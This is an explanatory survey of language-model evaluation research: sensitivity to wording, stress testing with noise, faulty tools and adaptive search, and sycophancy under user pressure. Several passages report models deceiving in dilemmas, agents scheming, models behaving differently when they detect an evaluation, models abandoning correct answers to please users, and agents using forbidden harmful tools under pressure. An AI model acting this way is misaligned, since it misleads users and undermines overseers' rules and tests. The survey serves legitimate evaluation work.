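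The formula doesn't give the number of stocks that a given attitude justifies. To estimate this, Bakshi and colleagues told each model that answers to the question were very reliable and recorded how strongly its advice then responded to them. When they weren't told this, five of the seven models responded 96% to 100% as strongly, so they seem to treat a single answer as almost perfectly reliable. By this standard, the seven models' advice moved 2.4 to 3.3 times as much as it should have.

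That ratio depends on the assumptions. The two interviews took place before and after the 2008 financial crisis, so some people had probably changed their minds for good reasons. A laboratory study that repeated a similar question after six months, with no crisis in between, gives a reliability of 0.57, which lowers the ratio to between 1.8 and 2.4. At a reliability of 0.8, the ratio would be about 1.1 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 1.3 to 1.5 for the others. The models may also have ignored the note about reliability or read it as an instruction to rely more on the answer.

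Telling the models that a client's answer was unreliable made their recommendations vary less, but it also raised the average recommendation for clients unwilling to take any financial risk from 4% stocks to 22%. Bakshi and colleagues point out that this corrects for a client who answered carelessly but overrides one who meant it, and that a single answer isn't enough to tell these clients apart.

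A human adviser could ask the client whether a changed answer was deliberate. Bakshi and colleagues simulated this using 200 households whose latest answer was one level away from their previous one. In one version, the client replies that the new answer was a mistake, and in another, the client confirms that the change was deliberate.

| Method | Change in advice after a mistaken answer | Response to a deliberate change, compared with advising at once |
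|---|---|---|
| Advise at once | 33.5 points | 100% |
| Add a note that the answer is unreliable | 17.8 points | 52% |
| Ask one clarifying question | 1.9 points | 112% |

The scripted replies were unambiguous, so this is a best case. But the approach gives evaluators a good way to measure both how much advice changes when it shouldn't and how much it changes when it should.

### Refusing and deceiving

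Safety researchers call a model's behavioural tendency a propensity. *Methodology for inferring propensities of LLMs* defines the term as what a model will try to do rather than what it can do. An evaluator can check whether a measured propensity depends on phrasing by repeating the test in several neutral wordings and comparing how often the behaviour occurs with each.

*LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) tested whether models refuse more often when the prompt begins by explaining that the request comes from a lawyer or a supreme court. A small check of sensitivity to wording used new versions of these introductions, matched for length and style, on 200 requests about sexual offences or similar material. For a Llama model, the refusal counts under the original and new wordings differed by only one (11 and 12 for the lawyer introduction). For a model called Apertus, the new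 wording raised refusals from 34 to 57 with the lawyer introduction and from 29 to 55 (14.5% to 27.5%) with the court introduction.

After the rewording, refusals were still far more common than without an introduction, which supports the claim that a legal introduction increases them. But which model appeared more cautious depended on the wording. Google's Gemma refused 43 and 34 requests under the two wordings of the court introduction, more than Apertus under one wording and fewer under the other.

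In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between an honest and a deceptive option in dilemmas where honesty had a downside, such as losing a raise by admitting that a colleague did the work. The models favoured honesty about 80% of the time when they answered without reasoning first. The researchers then varied the word choice, the punctuation and the order of the two options. Honest answers rarely changed, but a substantial share of the deceptive ones became honest. Yuan and colleagues infer that deception is a less stable state inside the model than honesty.

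The difference in how often answers change is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the less common answer will usually change more often. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of choosing honesty in every wording of every dilemma. Rewording would then reverse 20% of its honest answers and 80% of its deceptive ones, even though the dilemmas behind the two sets of answers don't differ. The overall rate of deception would stay at 20%, because equal numbers of answers would change in each direction. Part of the effect may also come from the order of the options, since the models tended to favour whichever came last.

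Yuan and colleagues have other evidence that avoids this problem, though it is mixed. For pairs of answers that chose the same option, they moved gradually from the model's internal state behind one answer to its state behind the other. In Gemma 3 12B, the probability of that option fell below 50% somewhere along 31 of 192 paths between deceptive answers, and along none of the paths between honest answers. In Qwen3 4B, this did not happen on any path until they added noise.

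The rate can also change with the judge. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) gave models 20 tasks, each in two paraphrases and with three introductions. OLMo 3 7B Instruct refused 59.3% of the time when the prompt described the task as part of an internal safety evaluation, 55.0% when it mentioned a live user and 47.5% when it mentioned neither. Four other models appeared to react differently to the evaluation label, but most of these differences between models lost statistical significance when a second judge classified the same replies. The first judge decided whether the model had helped with a harmful task, and the second decided whether the text contained unsafe material. Burnat and Davidson left the comparison between the effects of the introductions and the paraphrases to a larger study.

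*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) reports an even larger apparent change in a test of how small models respond when a user disputes their answer. Models abandoned their answers 0.9% of the time with one wording of the objection, and 25% to 30% of the time with three others. But those three left out a request to reconsider, and many of the replies objected to something in the user's message. For example, when a message claimed that the model's friends disagreed, models replied that they had no friends. In a second round of grading, such replies made up 50% to 99% of the supposed abandonments, depending on the model.

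These results weaken claims about a model's character that rest on one wording. A single deceptive reply shows that a model can produce one, but not that it would do so if a user phrased the same request differently. Elstner describes agents, prompted to pursue goals of their own, whose rate of scheming fell from 59% to 7% when they lost access to one tool. Because this drop followed a change in the situation rather than the wording, it helps show when the behaviour occurs, and a good description of the agents' tendencies would include it.

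AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that strategic factors influenced unsanctioned behaviour about as much as non-strategic ones, such as clearer instructions. It concludes that earlier one-off incidents are partly a sign of genuine misalignment in those situations. Models may also have broader tendencies. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested 24 models in 904 scenarios and found that models that scored high in one category, such as honesty, tended to score high in others. Averaging over so many scenarios can cancel out much of the effect of individual wordings, so a model that is more honest than another overall could still lie more often in a particular conversation.

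## What happens as inputs become noisier, longer or faulty?

Engineers have stress-tested systems since at least the 1960s, running them beyond their normal capacity to find weaknesses and confirm that they still meet their specifications. In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) applied stress testing to programs that decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), a survey of such programs and their tests, credits Naik and colleagues with introducing the term to that field.

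Naik and colleagues sorted the errors of the best available model by likely cause, then wrote software to produce thousands of new items that targeted those causes. Competence tests required a skill, such as recognising that "I love the Cinderella story" contradicts "I hate the Cinderella story". Distraction tests added irrelevant words, and noise tests misspelled a word. The best model got 74% of ordinary items right, 51% of items with one misspelled word, and 15% of items with opposites such as "love" and "hate", where random guessing would get 33%.

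CheckList, a method that Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2020, borrows from software testing and organises tests by capability. Some tests check that the output stays the same, while others check that it changes in an expected direction. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour and colleagues define a stress test as one that checks a specific requirement that ordinary test data doesn't cover. They found that models with equal scores on ordinary data could perform very differently on stress tests, even when the models differed only in the random starting point of their training.

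These tests mostly apply one fixed level of difficulty. Golsefid damages mathematics problems at five levels, which is closer to how engineers add load until something fails.

### When stopping is the right response

Stress can remove information that a system needs, so the right response may be to ask a question, decline to answer or stop. Rabanser and colleagues take their criterion from fields such as aviation and car safety, where a robust system's performance should worsen gradually rather than fail abruptly. Many safety systems also have a safe mode that limits what they do when uncertainty is too high. Similarly, an airline's agent could answer questions about baggage rules but refuse to change bookings when its database is down.

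To test for this, evaluators have to record more than right and wrong answers. Suppose two customer-service systems each receive 100 badly damaged requests:

| Outcome | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the right action | 66 | 66 |
| Asks for the missing information or stops | 30 | 2 |
| Takes a wrong action | 4 | 32 |

Systems A and B both have an accuracy of 66%, but System B takes eight times as many wrong actions. However, if a person could have understood 20 of the 30 requests that System A asked about, System A is too cautious, and customers will find it tiresome. The evaluator therefore needs to know which requests are still clear enough to act on.

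### How to read a decline curve

A decline curve shows accuracy at each level of stress. Here are two invented systems with the same accuracy on clean inputs:

| Noise level | First system | Share of clean accuracy kept | Second system | Share of clean accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.90 | 100% | 0.90 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.88 | 98% | 0.85 | 94% |
| 2 | 0.85 | 94% | 0.80 | 89% |
| 3 | 0.70 | 78% | 0.75 | 83% |
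| 4 | 0.66 | 73% | 0.69 | 77% |

Mean retained performance summarises the curve as the average of these shares over the four noisy levels. It is 86% for both systems, so it doesn't distinguish between them. The curve can also be summarised by the noise level at which a system's accuracy falls below a chosen limit. If the limit is 90% of clean accuracy, which is 0.81 here, the first system crosses it between levels two and three, and the second between levels one and two. The first system loses less accuracy under light noise but then drops 15 points in a single step.

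Which system is better depends on how often each level occurs in use. If 70% of real messages are at level one, 20% at level two, 8% at level three and 2% at level four, the first system would get about 86% of them right and the second about 83%. The second would be better for a service whose messages are mostly at levels three and four.

Small steps in a curve can be due to chance. With 200 items per level, the difference between two independent accuracies near 0.9 has a standard error of about 3 points, so the first system's drop from 0.90 to 0.88 could easily be chance. The drop from 0.85 to 0.70 is almost four standard errors, but the curve doesn't show where between the two levels the drop happens. To find out, an evaluator would need to test more levels in between.

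If these were multiple-choice questions with four options, random guessing would score about 0.25. The first system keeps 73% of its clean accuracy at level four, but it would keep only 63% of its margin over guessing.

It also helps to have people answer the same items at every noise level. If their accuracy also falls sharply at level three, the noise has probably removed information, so we shouldn't expect any system to do much better.

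### More noise, and more than one kind

Romanou and colleagues measured decline curves for two open models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B. They varied the number of typos in each prompt and, separately, the number of spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around it.

Accuracy fell fairly steadily as typos increased, as one would expect if each typo makes the question a little harder to read. Padding had less regular effects. Adding more spaces or line breaks often changed scores little or moved them slightly up and down, while adding more quotation marks caused sharper drops.

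The results for padding are more worrying than those for typos, even where the losses are smaller, because putting spaces or quotation marks around a prompt leaves its text intact. Enough typos can make a question unreadable, and Romanou and colleagues don't describe a separate check that the questions were still answerable at the highest typo levels. In their main experiment, the standard setting of five spaces on each side lowered Qwen3 32B's average score by 5.4 points. They ran each prompt only once, so the smaller changes in score may be due to chance.

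Real messages often have several faults at once. Romanou and colleagues applied pairs of changes to MMLU questions and gave the altered questions to Qwen3 8B. Two changes together usually lowered accuracy more than either did alone, with drops of up to about 45 percentage points. The second change rarely offset the harm from the first.

Two changes can lower a score more together than either does alone without interacting. If typos lower the score by 8 points and quotation marks lower it by 16, one would expect both together to lower it by about 24. Only a loss well above 24 would suggest that each makes the other worse. It would be useful to publish the difference between the actual and expected loss for every pair of changes.

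The order of the two changes also affected the results. The two orders can produce different text, so the difference may not come from the model itself. For example, a program that deletes small words will remove "of", but may miss it if another program has already split it into "o f". Romanou and colleagues took steps to prevent the second change from overwriting the first, but that wouldn't necessarily rule out this effect.

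Some of the largest losses may also come from scoring. The models had to put their answer between two tags, and the scoring software ignored everything else. With quotation marks around the prompt and solved examples included, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 10.7% across the six multiple-choice benchmarks. Guessing on four-option questions would score about 25%, so many of its answers were probably missing or in the wrong format. If the same thing happened to Qwen3 8B, part of its 45-point drop came from answers the software couldn't find. Evaluators can check for this by reporting unreadable answers separately from wrong ones.

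### Irrelevant and long text

Adding irrelevant text makes an input longer and also introduces words that can mislead the model. Naik and colleagues' distraction tests help to separate these two effects. They added statements that are always true, which can't change whether one sentence follows from another. The losses below are averages over their six models, calculated from the published accuracies on one of the two test sets:

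| Added text | Added to | Average loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| "and true is true", once | Second sentence | 17.2 points |
| "and false is not true", once | Second sentence | 23.3 points |
| "and true is true", five times | First sentence | 17.7 points |

Five repetitions lowered scores about as much as one, but the comparison is inexact because they were in a different sentence. Swapping in a phrase of nearly the same length that contained "not" lowered scores by another 6 points. The models tended to predict a contradiction whenever the input contained a strong negative word. For these models, the content of the irrelevant text therefore seems to have mattered more than its length.

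The strange added phrases didn't confuse people much. Human annotators agreed with the correct label on 91% of items with one "and true is true" and 85% of items with five, similar to their agreement on ordinary items. But these models were far simpler than today's, and 20 extra words is very little compared with the documents and conversations people now put into a prompt.

Inputs grow longer during a conversation, because the system usually receives the earlier messages again with each new one. Rabanser and colleagues describe how Microsoft's Bing chatbot, launched as a preview in 2023, drifted from its persona in long conversations and sometimes became hostile or claimed to have feelings. Microsoft responded by limiting the length of conversations.

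This case suggests length was part of the problem, but the case wasn't an experiment. People who talk to a chatbot for hours may also raise stranger subjects than people who ask one question. The chatbot's earlier replies were also part of its input, so one odd answer could have made another more likely.

To separate these causes, an evaluator could put the same question into several versions of a prompt:

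1. The question with only the text needed to answer it.
2. The same, plus several thousand words on an unrelated subject.
3. The same, plus an equal amount of text on the same subject that doesn't affect the answer.
4. Versions 2 and 3 with the necessary text at the beginning, in the middle and at the end.

A drop from version 1 to version 2 would be mainly due to length, and a further drop in version 3 would be mainly due to distraction. Version 4 would show whether the position of the necessary text matters. For conversations, the evaluator could also replace the model's earlier replies with correct ones and check whether its later answers improve.

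### Broken tools and changed formats

An agent's input includes whatever its tools return, and those tools can fail or change. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models under both conditions, using the general-assistant and airline tasks from their paraphrase test.

In the fault test, software sat between the agent and its tools and gave each call a 20% chance of a fault. The faults were of seven kinds:

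| Fault | Share of faults |
|---|---|
| The request takes too long | 30% |
| The server reports an internal error | 25% |
| The server reports too many requests | 20% |
| The network connection fails | 15% |
| The reply is incomplete | 5% |
| The reply is malformed | 3% |
| The reply is empty | 2% |

In the format test, the tools worked but presented their data differently. An airline database that had returned "flight_number" and "14:00:00" might now return "flightNumber" and "2:00 PM". The names in the tools' instructions also changed, and the software translated the agent's requests back into the original names so that the database stayed the same.

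Unlike with paraphrased instructions, most models scored near the maximum on both tests. Rabanser and colleagues call this a ceiling effect, which occurs when a test is too easy to distinguish between most systems. The agents may be that robust, or the faults may have been too mild.

The details of the fault test suggest that it was milder than a 20% fault rate implies. Rabanser and colleagues describe the agent as retrying a failed call, but in their published pseudocode the test software does this itself. It tries up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success, before it passes the fault to the agent. If the experiments followed this code, the chance that the agent received a fault on any given call was

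```
0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021
```

or about 2%. In a task with ten calls, only 19% of attempts would contain a fault that reached the agent, compared with 89% if every fault did.

This limits how low the scores could have gone. An agent that makes ten calls per task and fails every time it meets a fault would still keep about 81% of its accuracy. With three calls per task, it would keep about 94%, which is hard to distinguish from a perfect score in a test with 26 tasks. So scores near the maximum are reasonable evidence of robustness on long tasks but weak evidence on short ones.

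Nine in ten faults were timeouts or explicit errors, which are the easiest to notice. An empty reply is more dangerous because an agent can mistake it for a real result, for example by concluding that a customer has no bookings. But under the published code, an agent would receive an empty reply only about once in 2,400 calls.

The format changes were also limited, because Rabanser and colleagues defined three strengths of change but used only the middle one. The strongest would also have abbreviated names, rearranged the structure of the data and added irrelevant text. Running all three would have shown how performance declines as the changes get stronger, and might have shown where the agents start to fail.

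On the general-assistant tasks, the format test also changed the question itself. In one example, the software put the question in lower case, wrote out the date in words and added "please" and "thank you". Most models handled such changes well, so the losses from paraphrases probably came from larger wording changes.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cover only a small part of what agents encounter in practice and leave out tool updates and changes in document layout. The results suggest that most of these agents handle brief, clearly reported faults and simple format changes. They provide much less evidence about how agents handle faults that persist or go unreported.

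Both tests compare accuracy without faults to accuracy with faults of a single strength, so they can't show whether performance declines gradually as faults worsen. On the general-assistant tasks, an answer has to match the reference, so an agent that honestly reports that its only source is unavailable would get the same mark as one that invents an answer.

A harder test could let every fault reach the agent and raise the fault rate in steps. In some tasks, a tool could fail and never recover, so that the right response is to stop and explain why. In others, a tool could return data that looks normal but is out of date. The evaluator would count how often the agent noticed the problem and told the user.

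### Searching for the worst combination

When there are many possible faults, an evaluator can't test every combination. Adaptive stress testing uses earlier results to decide what to test next. Researchers previously used it on aircraft collision-avoidance systems and self-driving cars. *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations* (Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues, 2025) applied it to language models that drive a simulated car.

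At each moment, the model receives a written description of the traffic and chooses one of five actions: merge left, merge right, accelerate, slow down or do nothing. The test can change nine things. It can set a cautious or an aggressive driving style, remove any of four kinds of sensor reading (position, speed, acceleration or lane), remove the solved examples, add noise to the readings, or shuffle the order of the details. Each setting has one driving style and at least one kind of sensor reading, which gives 2 × 15 × 8 = 240 settings.

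The search works as follows:

1. The program freezes the simulation at one moment.
2. It applies a change, such as removing the speed readings, and writes five prompts with that setting.
3. It collects the model's five decisions and calculates how undesirable they are.
4. It rewards the change by how much worse the decisions became.
5. It adds further changes or goes back and tries others, returning more often to the branches of the tree that have earned high rewards.

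Chakraborty and colleagues tried three measures of undesirable behaviour. Two measure disagreement among the five decisions, and one of these is the same scaled entropy that Errica and colleagues use for sensitivity. It is 0.42 when three decisions are to accelerate and two are to slow down. The third uses the simulator's score, which penalises crashes.

The searches covered 20 traffic situations and used three small open models. The table shows how often a tested setting led to more than two different actions among the five decisions, using entropy as the measure. The limited searches tested about 60 of the 240 settings.

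| Model | Full search | Limited search, many changes deep | Limited search, fewer changes deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| Dolphin 3.0 8B | 53% | 54% | 51% |
| Qwen3 8B | 24% | 18% | 27% |

In one dangerous situation, Llama was about equally likely to accelerate or slow down. Some of this disagreement is chance, because the models ran at a temperature of 0.7 and their outputs would have varied even with identical prompts. Repeating the unchanged prompt would measure how much they vary by chance.

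Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that a limited search can replace a full one with about a quarter of the testing. The table partly supports this, since both searches found similar shares of bad settings. But a search that is good at finding bad settings should find a higher share of them than exists overall. Sixty settings chosen at random should give about the same share as the full search, so this measure gives little sign that the guidance helped. A direct comparison with random selection would show whether it did.

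Chakraborty and colleagues also used the results to predict when a model would be uncertain in new situations. For each one, the program looked up the most similar situation it had already searched. After full searches, the predictions were good for Qwen, with an AUC of 85 (50 is chance and 100 is perfect), but poor for Llama (63) and Dolphin (56). Prompts from the crash-based search sometimes made Qwen crash. The researchers suggest that the 20 situations were too few to resemble many of the new ones.

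The method is like an attack because it reacts to the model's answers, but it can only use changes that a faulty sensor or an ordinary prompt could produce. Its findings are therefore useful to engineers, who might design the system to switch to a simpler controller whenever the speed readings disappear.

The shares in the table don't estimate how often these models would fail on the road. The search deliberately looks for bad settings and treats the loss of any one sensor as equally likely. Chakraborty and colleagues chose the 20 situations for their variety, which gives unusual traffic extra weight. Disagreement also isn't always a failure, since several actions may be safe on an empty road.

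To estimate everyday failures, an evaluator has to weight each condition by how often it occurs:

```
everyday failure rate = sum of (frequency of condition × failure rate in that condition)
```

Suppose a model fails in 5% of cases when all its sensors work and in 60% when three are missing. If three sensors are missing in one of every 1,000 cases, the overall failure rate in everyday use is 5.06%. A simple average of the two rates would give 32.5%. The stress test measures the 60% failure rate, but calculating the everyday rate also requires records of how often three sensors are missing in use.

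## What happens when a user or a task puts pressure on the model?

Pressure gives a model a reason to change its behaviour without any new evidence about the right answer, whereas the broken tools and missing sensors in the previous section limit what a system can know or do. A user may repeat a false claim, insist, or say that the matter is urgent. An agent may have a goal that it can reach only by breaking a rule. Evaluators treat this kind of pressure as a form of stress test, using "stress" to describe the situation without implying that the model feels anything.

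Much of the research concerns sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users or support their beliefs even when those beliefs are wrong.

### A test with pushback

A basic conversational test has four steps:

1. Ask a question with a known answer.
2. Record the model's answer.
3. Push back without giving any evidence.
4. Record whether the answer changes, and repeat steps 3 and 4 for as many turns as the test allows.

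Step 2 is necessary because a user can't talk a model out of an answer it never had. HAUNT, a test described in Stuff (2026), includes this check. The model writes true and false statements about a film or book, then tries to verify them in a new conversation. After that, a user mentions one of the false statements as if it were true, for example by praising a scene that doesn't exist.

The test also needs two controls. Suppose the question is which planet is closest to the Sun:

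| Follow-up | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure | "No, it's Venus. Everyone knows that." | Keep "Mercury" |
| Neutral follow-up | "Please give your answer again." | Keep "Mercury" |
| Valid correction of a wrong answer | "Mercury is about 58 million km from the Sun, and Venus is about 108 million km." | Change "Venus" to "Mercury" |

The neutral follow-up shows how often answers change just because the conversation continues. Even a mild question can change many answers. *Comparing ChatGPT and GPT-4 performance in USMLE soft skill assessments* reports an early test in which the models were asked "are you sure?" after each of 80 medical exam questions. ChatGPT changed 66 of its answers, including 40 of the 50 that were right, and its accuracy fell from 62.5% to 30%. GPT-4 changed none of its answers, including the eight that were wrong.

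A test needs to include valid corrections from the user to distinguish firmness from stubbornness. *FIGS* (2026) criticises an earlier test, SYCON Bench, for leaving them out. The simulated user in SYCON Bench never gives the model a good reason to change its position, so a model that ignored everything the user said would get a perfect score.

These are the main measures:

```
right-to-wrong rate = answers that change from right to wrong
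                      / answers that were right at first
turn of flip        = first turn at which the model abandons its answer
number of flips     = how often it changes sides in one conversation
recovery rate       = changed answers that the model later corrects
                      / answers that changed from right to wrong
```

The second and third measures come from SYCON Bench, a set of 500 five-turn conversations that *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) introduced. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. Under pressure, it changes 24 of those answers to wrong ones, compared with 8 after a neutral follow-up. Its right-to-wrong rates are 30% and 10%, so pressure accounts for about 20 percentage points. If it later corrects 12 of the 24 answers, its recovery rate is 50%.

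Raw counts of changed answers can mislead when models start with different numbers of right answers. *Performance of the Large Language Models* challenged models three times on each of 237 questions from China's nursing exam. Gemini 2.0 Pro changed 43 right answers to wrong ones, and a model called Sider Fusion changed 27. If these counts compare first answers with final ones, the final scores imply that Gemini started with 205 right answers and Sider Fusion with 142. Their right-to-wrong rates would then be 21% and 19%.

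### The same false claim, fifty times

*AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a University of Arizona study published in *Scientific Reports*. Jordan Rodriguez and colleagues wrote 100 false statements, such as "Cheese is green", and repeated each one 50 times in a single conversation. They tested three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini), DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3 70B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Annotators marked whether each reply affirmed or rejected the statement, without knowing which model had written the reply.

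GPT-3.5 affirmed the false statement in 12.3% of its 5,000 replies, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did so in 3.1%. The other newer models stayed below 1.5%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest rate at 0.08%, or four replies. The number of statements GPT-3.5 affirmed also rose over the repetitions, from 3 of the 100 the first time to 18 the fiftieth time.

Sometimes GPT-3.5 rejected a statement, accepted it and then rejected it again, which the researchers call reverberation. According to Financial Express' *Why AI still gets things wrong, even when it sounds confident*, this happened in 34 of the model's 100 conversations. The share of affirming replies therefore understates how many conversations contained a reversal. A test that looked only at the last reply would also miss some reversals.

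Obscure statements made up 18% of the prompts but 23.4% of the affirmations, so models were about 1.4 times as likely to affirm them as to affirm other statements. These rates are harder to interpret because a reply that rejected the statement but added another serious falsehood also counted as an affirmation. To find out how much of GPT-3.5's drift came from the repetition, an evaluator would need equally long conversations that don't repeat the claim.

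A second experiment used 33 increasingly forceful prompts, from mild disagreement to insults, and occasionally restated the false claim. Arguing made most models less likely to accept the claim, although the researchers had expected the opposite. Inc. Russia reports that GPT-3.5's acceptance rate fell from 12.3% to 2.6%. One possible reason is that open hostility makes the disagreement more obvious than calm repetition does.

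DeepSeek-R1 was the exception, with a rise from 1% to 22.2%. In *Study*, the university's announcement, Kelley attributes the rise mostly to sarcastic replies that the researchers couldn't interpret reliably. The rise is therefore weak evidence that argument persuaded the model.

The third experiment measured whether models would correct their errors once the pressure was gone. The researchers took replies in which a model had affirmed a false statement and showed them to the same model in a new conversation. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 corrected all their errors, Llama 3 70B corrected 96%, and GPT-3.5 corrected only 32%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected none of its four errors, but a model that corrects half its errors on average would also miss all four about 6% of the time.

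### Newer models and a user who won't give up

Those seven models are now old. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer ones with a more demanding user. A language model played someone who sincerely holds a mistaken belief, read each reply and wrote a new one-sentence challenge, for up to 25 turns in total. It could choose from 24 tactics, including appeals to emotion and to common knowledge, but it could never concede.

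Half of the 200 opening questions contained a false assumption, for example, that traffic lights detect cars by weight. The other half asked for advice based on a stereotype. A judge model scored each reply from 4 (firmly holds the correct position) to 0 (collapse). A reply counted as a collapse only if the tested model stated the false belief as a general truth in its own voice.

The table shows the percentage of conversations in which each commercial model had collapsed by a given turn. The first reply comes before any pushback, so its percentage is the rate without pressure.

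| Model | False assumption: turn 1 / 5 / 25 | Stereotype: turn 1 / 5 / 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 / 51 / 97 | 0 / 41 / 62 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 / 50 / 92 | 0 / 30 / 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3 / 42 / 74 | 0 / 9 / 21 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2 / 25 / 65 | 0 / 0 / 20 |

The turn-1 figures count replies that never stated the correct position, and the figures for later turns include those replies. Without them, GPT-5.6 Terra went from right to wrong in 63 of 98 false-assumption cases (64%).

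These rates are far higher than the Arizona ones, but they don't show that newer models are more sycophantic. The Arizona rates are shares of replies, while these are shares of conversations with at least one collapse. The pressure also differed. With a fixed script instead of a user who reacted to its replies, DeepSeek V4 Pro's collapse rate by turn 5 was 20% rather than 50%.

A cumulative rate can only rise as a conversation gets longer, so it doesn't show whether continued pressure makes a model more likely to collapse. A better measure is how often the model collapses in conversations where it hasn't already done so. With false assumptions, Claude Sonnet 5 collapsed in 42 of 100 conversations by turn 5 and in 20 of the remaining 58 by turn 10. Of the 28 conversations in which it hadn't collapsed by turn 20, it collapsed in only 2 by turn 25. Most collapses happened early, but a test of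 five turns, the length of SYCON Bench, would still have missed many of them.

The average turn of collapse also needs careful interpretation, because it includes conversations where the model never collapsed. For Claude on stereotypes, the average was 21.5, with each of the 79 conversations without a collapse counted as 25 turns. In the 21 conversations where Claude did collapse, it did so at about turn 8 on average.

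Mistakes by the judge could inflate these rates, because a conversation ends at the first reply marked as a collapse. If the judge wrongly marked 2% of firm replies as collapses, a model that never wavered would appear to collapse in about 38% of conversations with 24 challenges. The judge probably makes fewer such errors on stereotypes, since it marked none of GPT-5.6 Terra's first 500 replies as collapses. It agreed with a human annotator 88% of the time on a sample of 100 replies from both sets. The judge was Claude Sonnet 5, so that model's results may also be biased.

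Some of the reasoning is visible for four of the seven models, including three of the commercial ones. In collapses where the reasoning was visible, it still contained the correct position 50% to 89% of the time, depending on the model and the set of questions. In the traffic-light conversation, DeepSeek V4 Pro's reasoning described agreement as a lie and included a plan to add a corrective note, but the reply left the note out. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model chooses to please the user. The visible reasoning suggests that ignorance wasn't the main problem, but it doesn't establish why the correct position was missing from the reply.

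Emotional appeals preceded a weaker reply in 44.3% of cases, compared with 21.6% for plain disagreement. This is only an association, because the simulated user chose its tactics in response to the conversation and may have appealed to emotion when the model's replies were already weakening. Assigning tactics at random would show whether emotional appeals cause weaker replies.

Pressure over more turns doesn't affect every model the same way. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) measured how often five models that handle both text and images yielded to the user in their reasoning. Three of the five yielded more often when the pressure was spread over several turns than when it came in a single turn, but Grok-4.2-Reasoning's rate fell from 37.1% to 10.9%.

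### Tasks that arrive in pieces

A model's performance can also fall when the user explains the task gradually, even if the user isn't wrong or insistent. This isn't pressure in the sense used above, because each message adds real information. But it shows how much the form of a conversation alone can lower performance, so a study of pressure has to rule out that cause.

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 instructions into pieces. In one example, a piece asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs, and other pieces add that he makes 20 an hour and that 2 melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before it is told about the melting will say three hours and must then revise its answer to five.

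The study covered six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and summaries, and 15 models, such as GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model received every task ten times in each of three forms: as the original instruction, as a single list of the instruction's pieces, and as one piece per turn from a simulated user.

Models kept 95% of their original performance when they received the split instructions as a list, so splitting lost little information. They kept only 61% when they received one piece per turn, even though a conversation ended as soon as the model gave a correct answer, which gave it several chances on many tasks. Strong models lost about as much as weak ones, and the two reasoning models did no better.

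Laban and colleagues also compared a model's good and bad runs of the same task. The 90th percentile score fell by 16% on average, while the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled. The models could often still solve the task, but their success depended much more on chance.

For two models and four of the tasks, the researchers also tried repeating information the user had already given:

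| How the model received the task | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, with earlier pieces repeated each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One piece per turn, then all pieces repeated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

In the last row, the final message contains the whole task, but the scores are still 18 and 14 points lower than when the task is given in a single message. The earlier conversation must account for most of that gap. Laban and colleagues found that models tend to propose full solutions too early and then rely on them too heavily. Users will probably get better results by starting a new conversation with all the details in one message than by sending another correction.

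### Deadlines, shortages and forbidden tools

An agent can be under pressure even when no one disputes its answer. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) puts agents in simulated jobs where two tools can complete the same task. One tool is safe. The instructions explicitly forbid the other and describe the harm it would do. The 979 scenarios involve cybersecurity, biological and chemical hazards, and AI systems that copy themselves or acquire resources.

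The safe tool always returns an error, and the agent learns that it didn't cause the error and can't fix it. The agent then receives up to twelve messages that grow more intense and come from increasingly senior people. There are six types of pressure, including deadlines, financial loss, scarce resources and the prospect of more power. Combined with the scenarios, they make 5,874 tests. A test ends when the agent uses the forbidden tool or the messages run out, so an agent passes by leaving the task unfinished.

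All the models in the study used the forbidden tool significantly more often under high pressure than without pressure. Of the four that Sehwag and colleagues compare in detail, OpenAI's o3 used it least and Gemini 2.5 Pro used it most, with a score of 79.0% under pressure.

Part of any increase could come from the agent having more chances to use the forbidden tool. If it had a 5% chance of using the tool after each message, whatever the message said, it would use it at least once in 46% of tests with twelve messages. A neutral control would give the agent the same number of errors and reminders without the deadlines or threats. The difference between the two conditions would measure the effect of pressure.

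### Whether the scenarios are believable

The main objection to these tests is that a model may recognise that the scenario is artificial. It might then behave better than usual because it is being watched, or worse because nothing real is at stake. As an earlier section described, OLMo 3 7B refused more tasks when the prompt mentioned a safety evaluation, so such cues can change behaviour.

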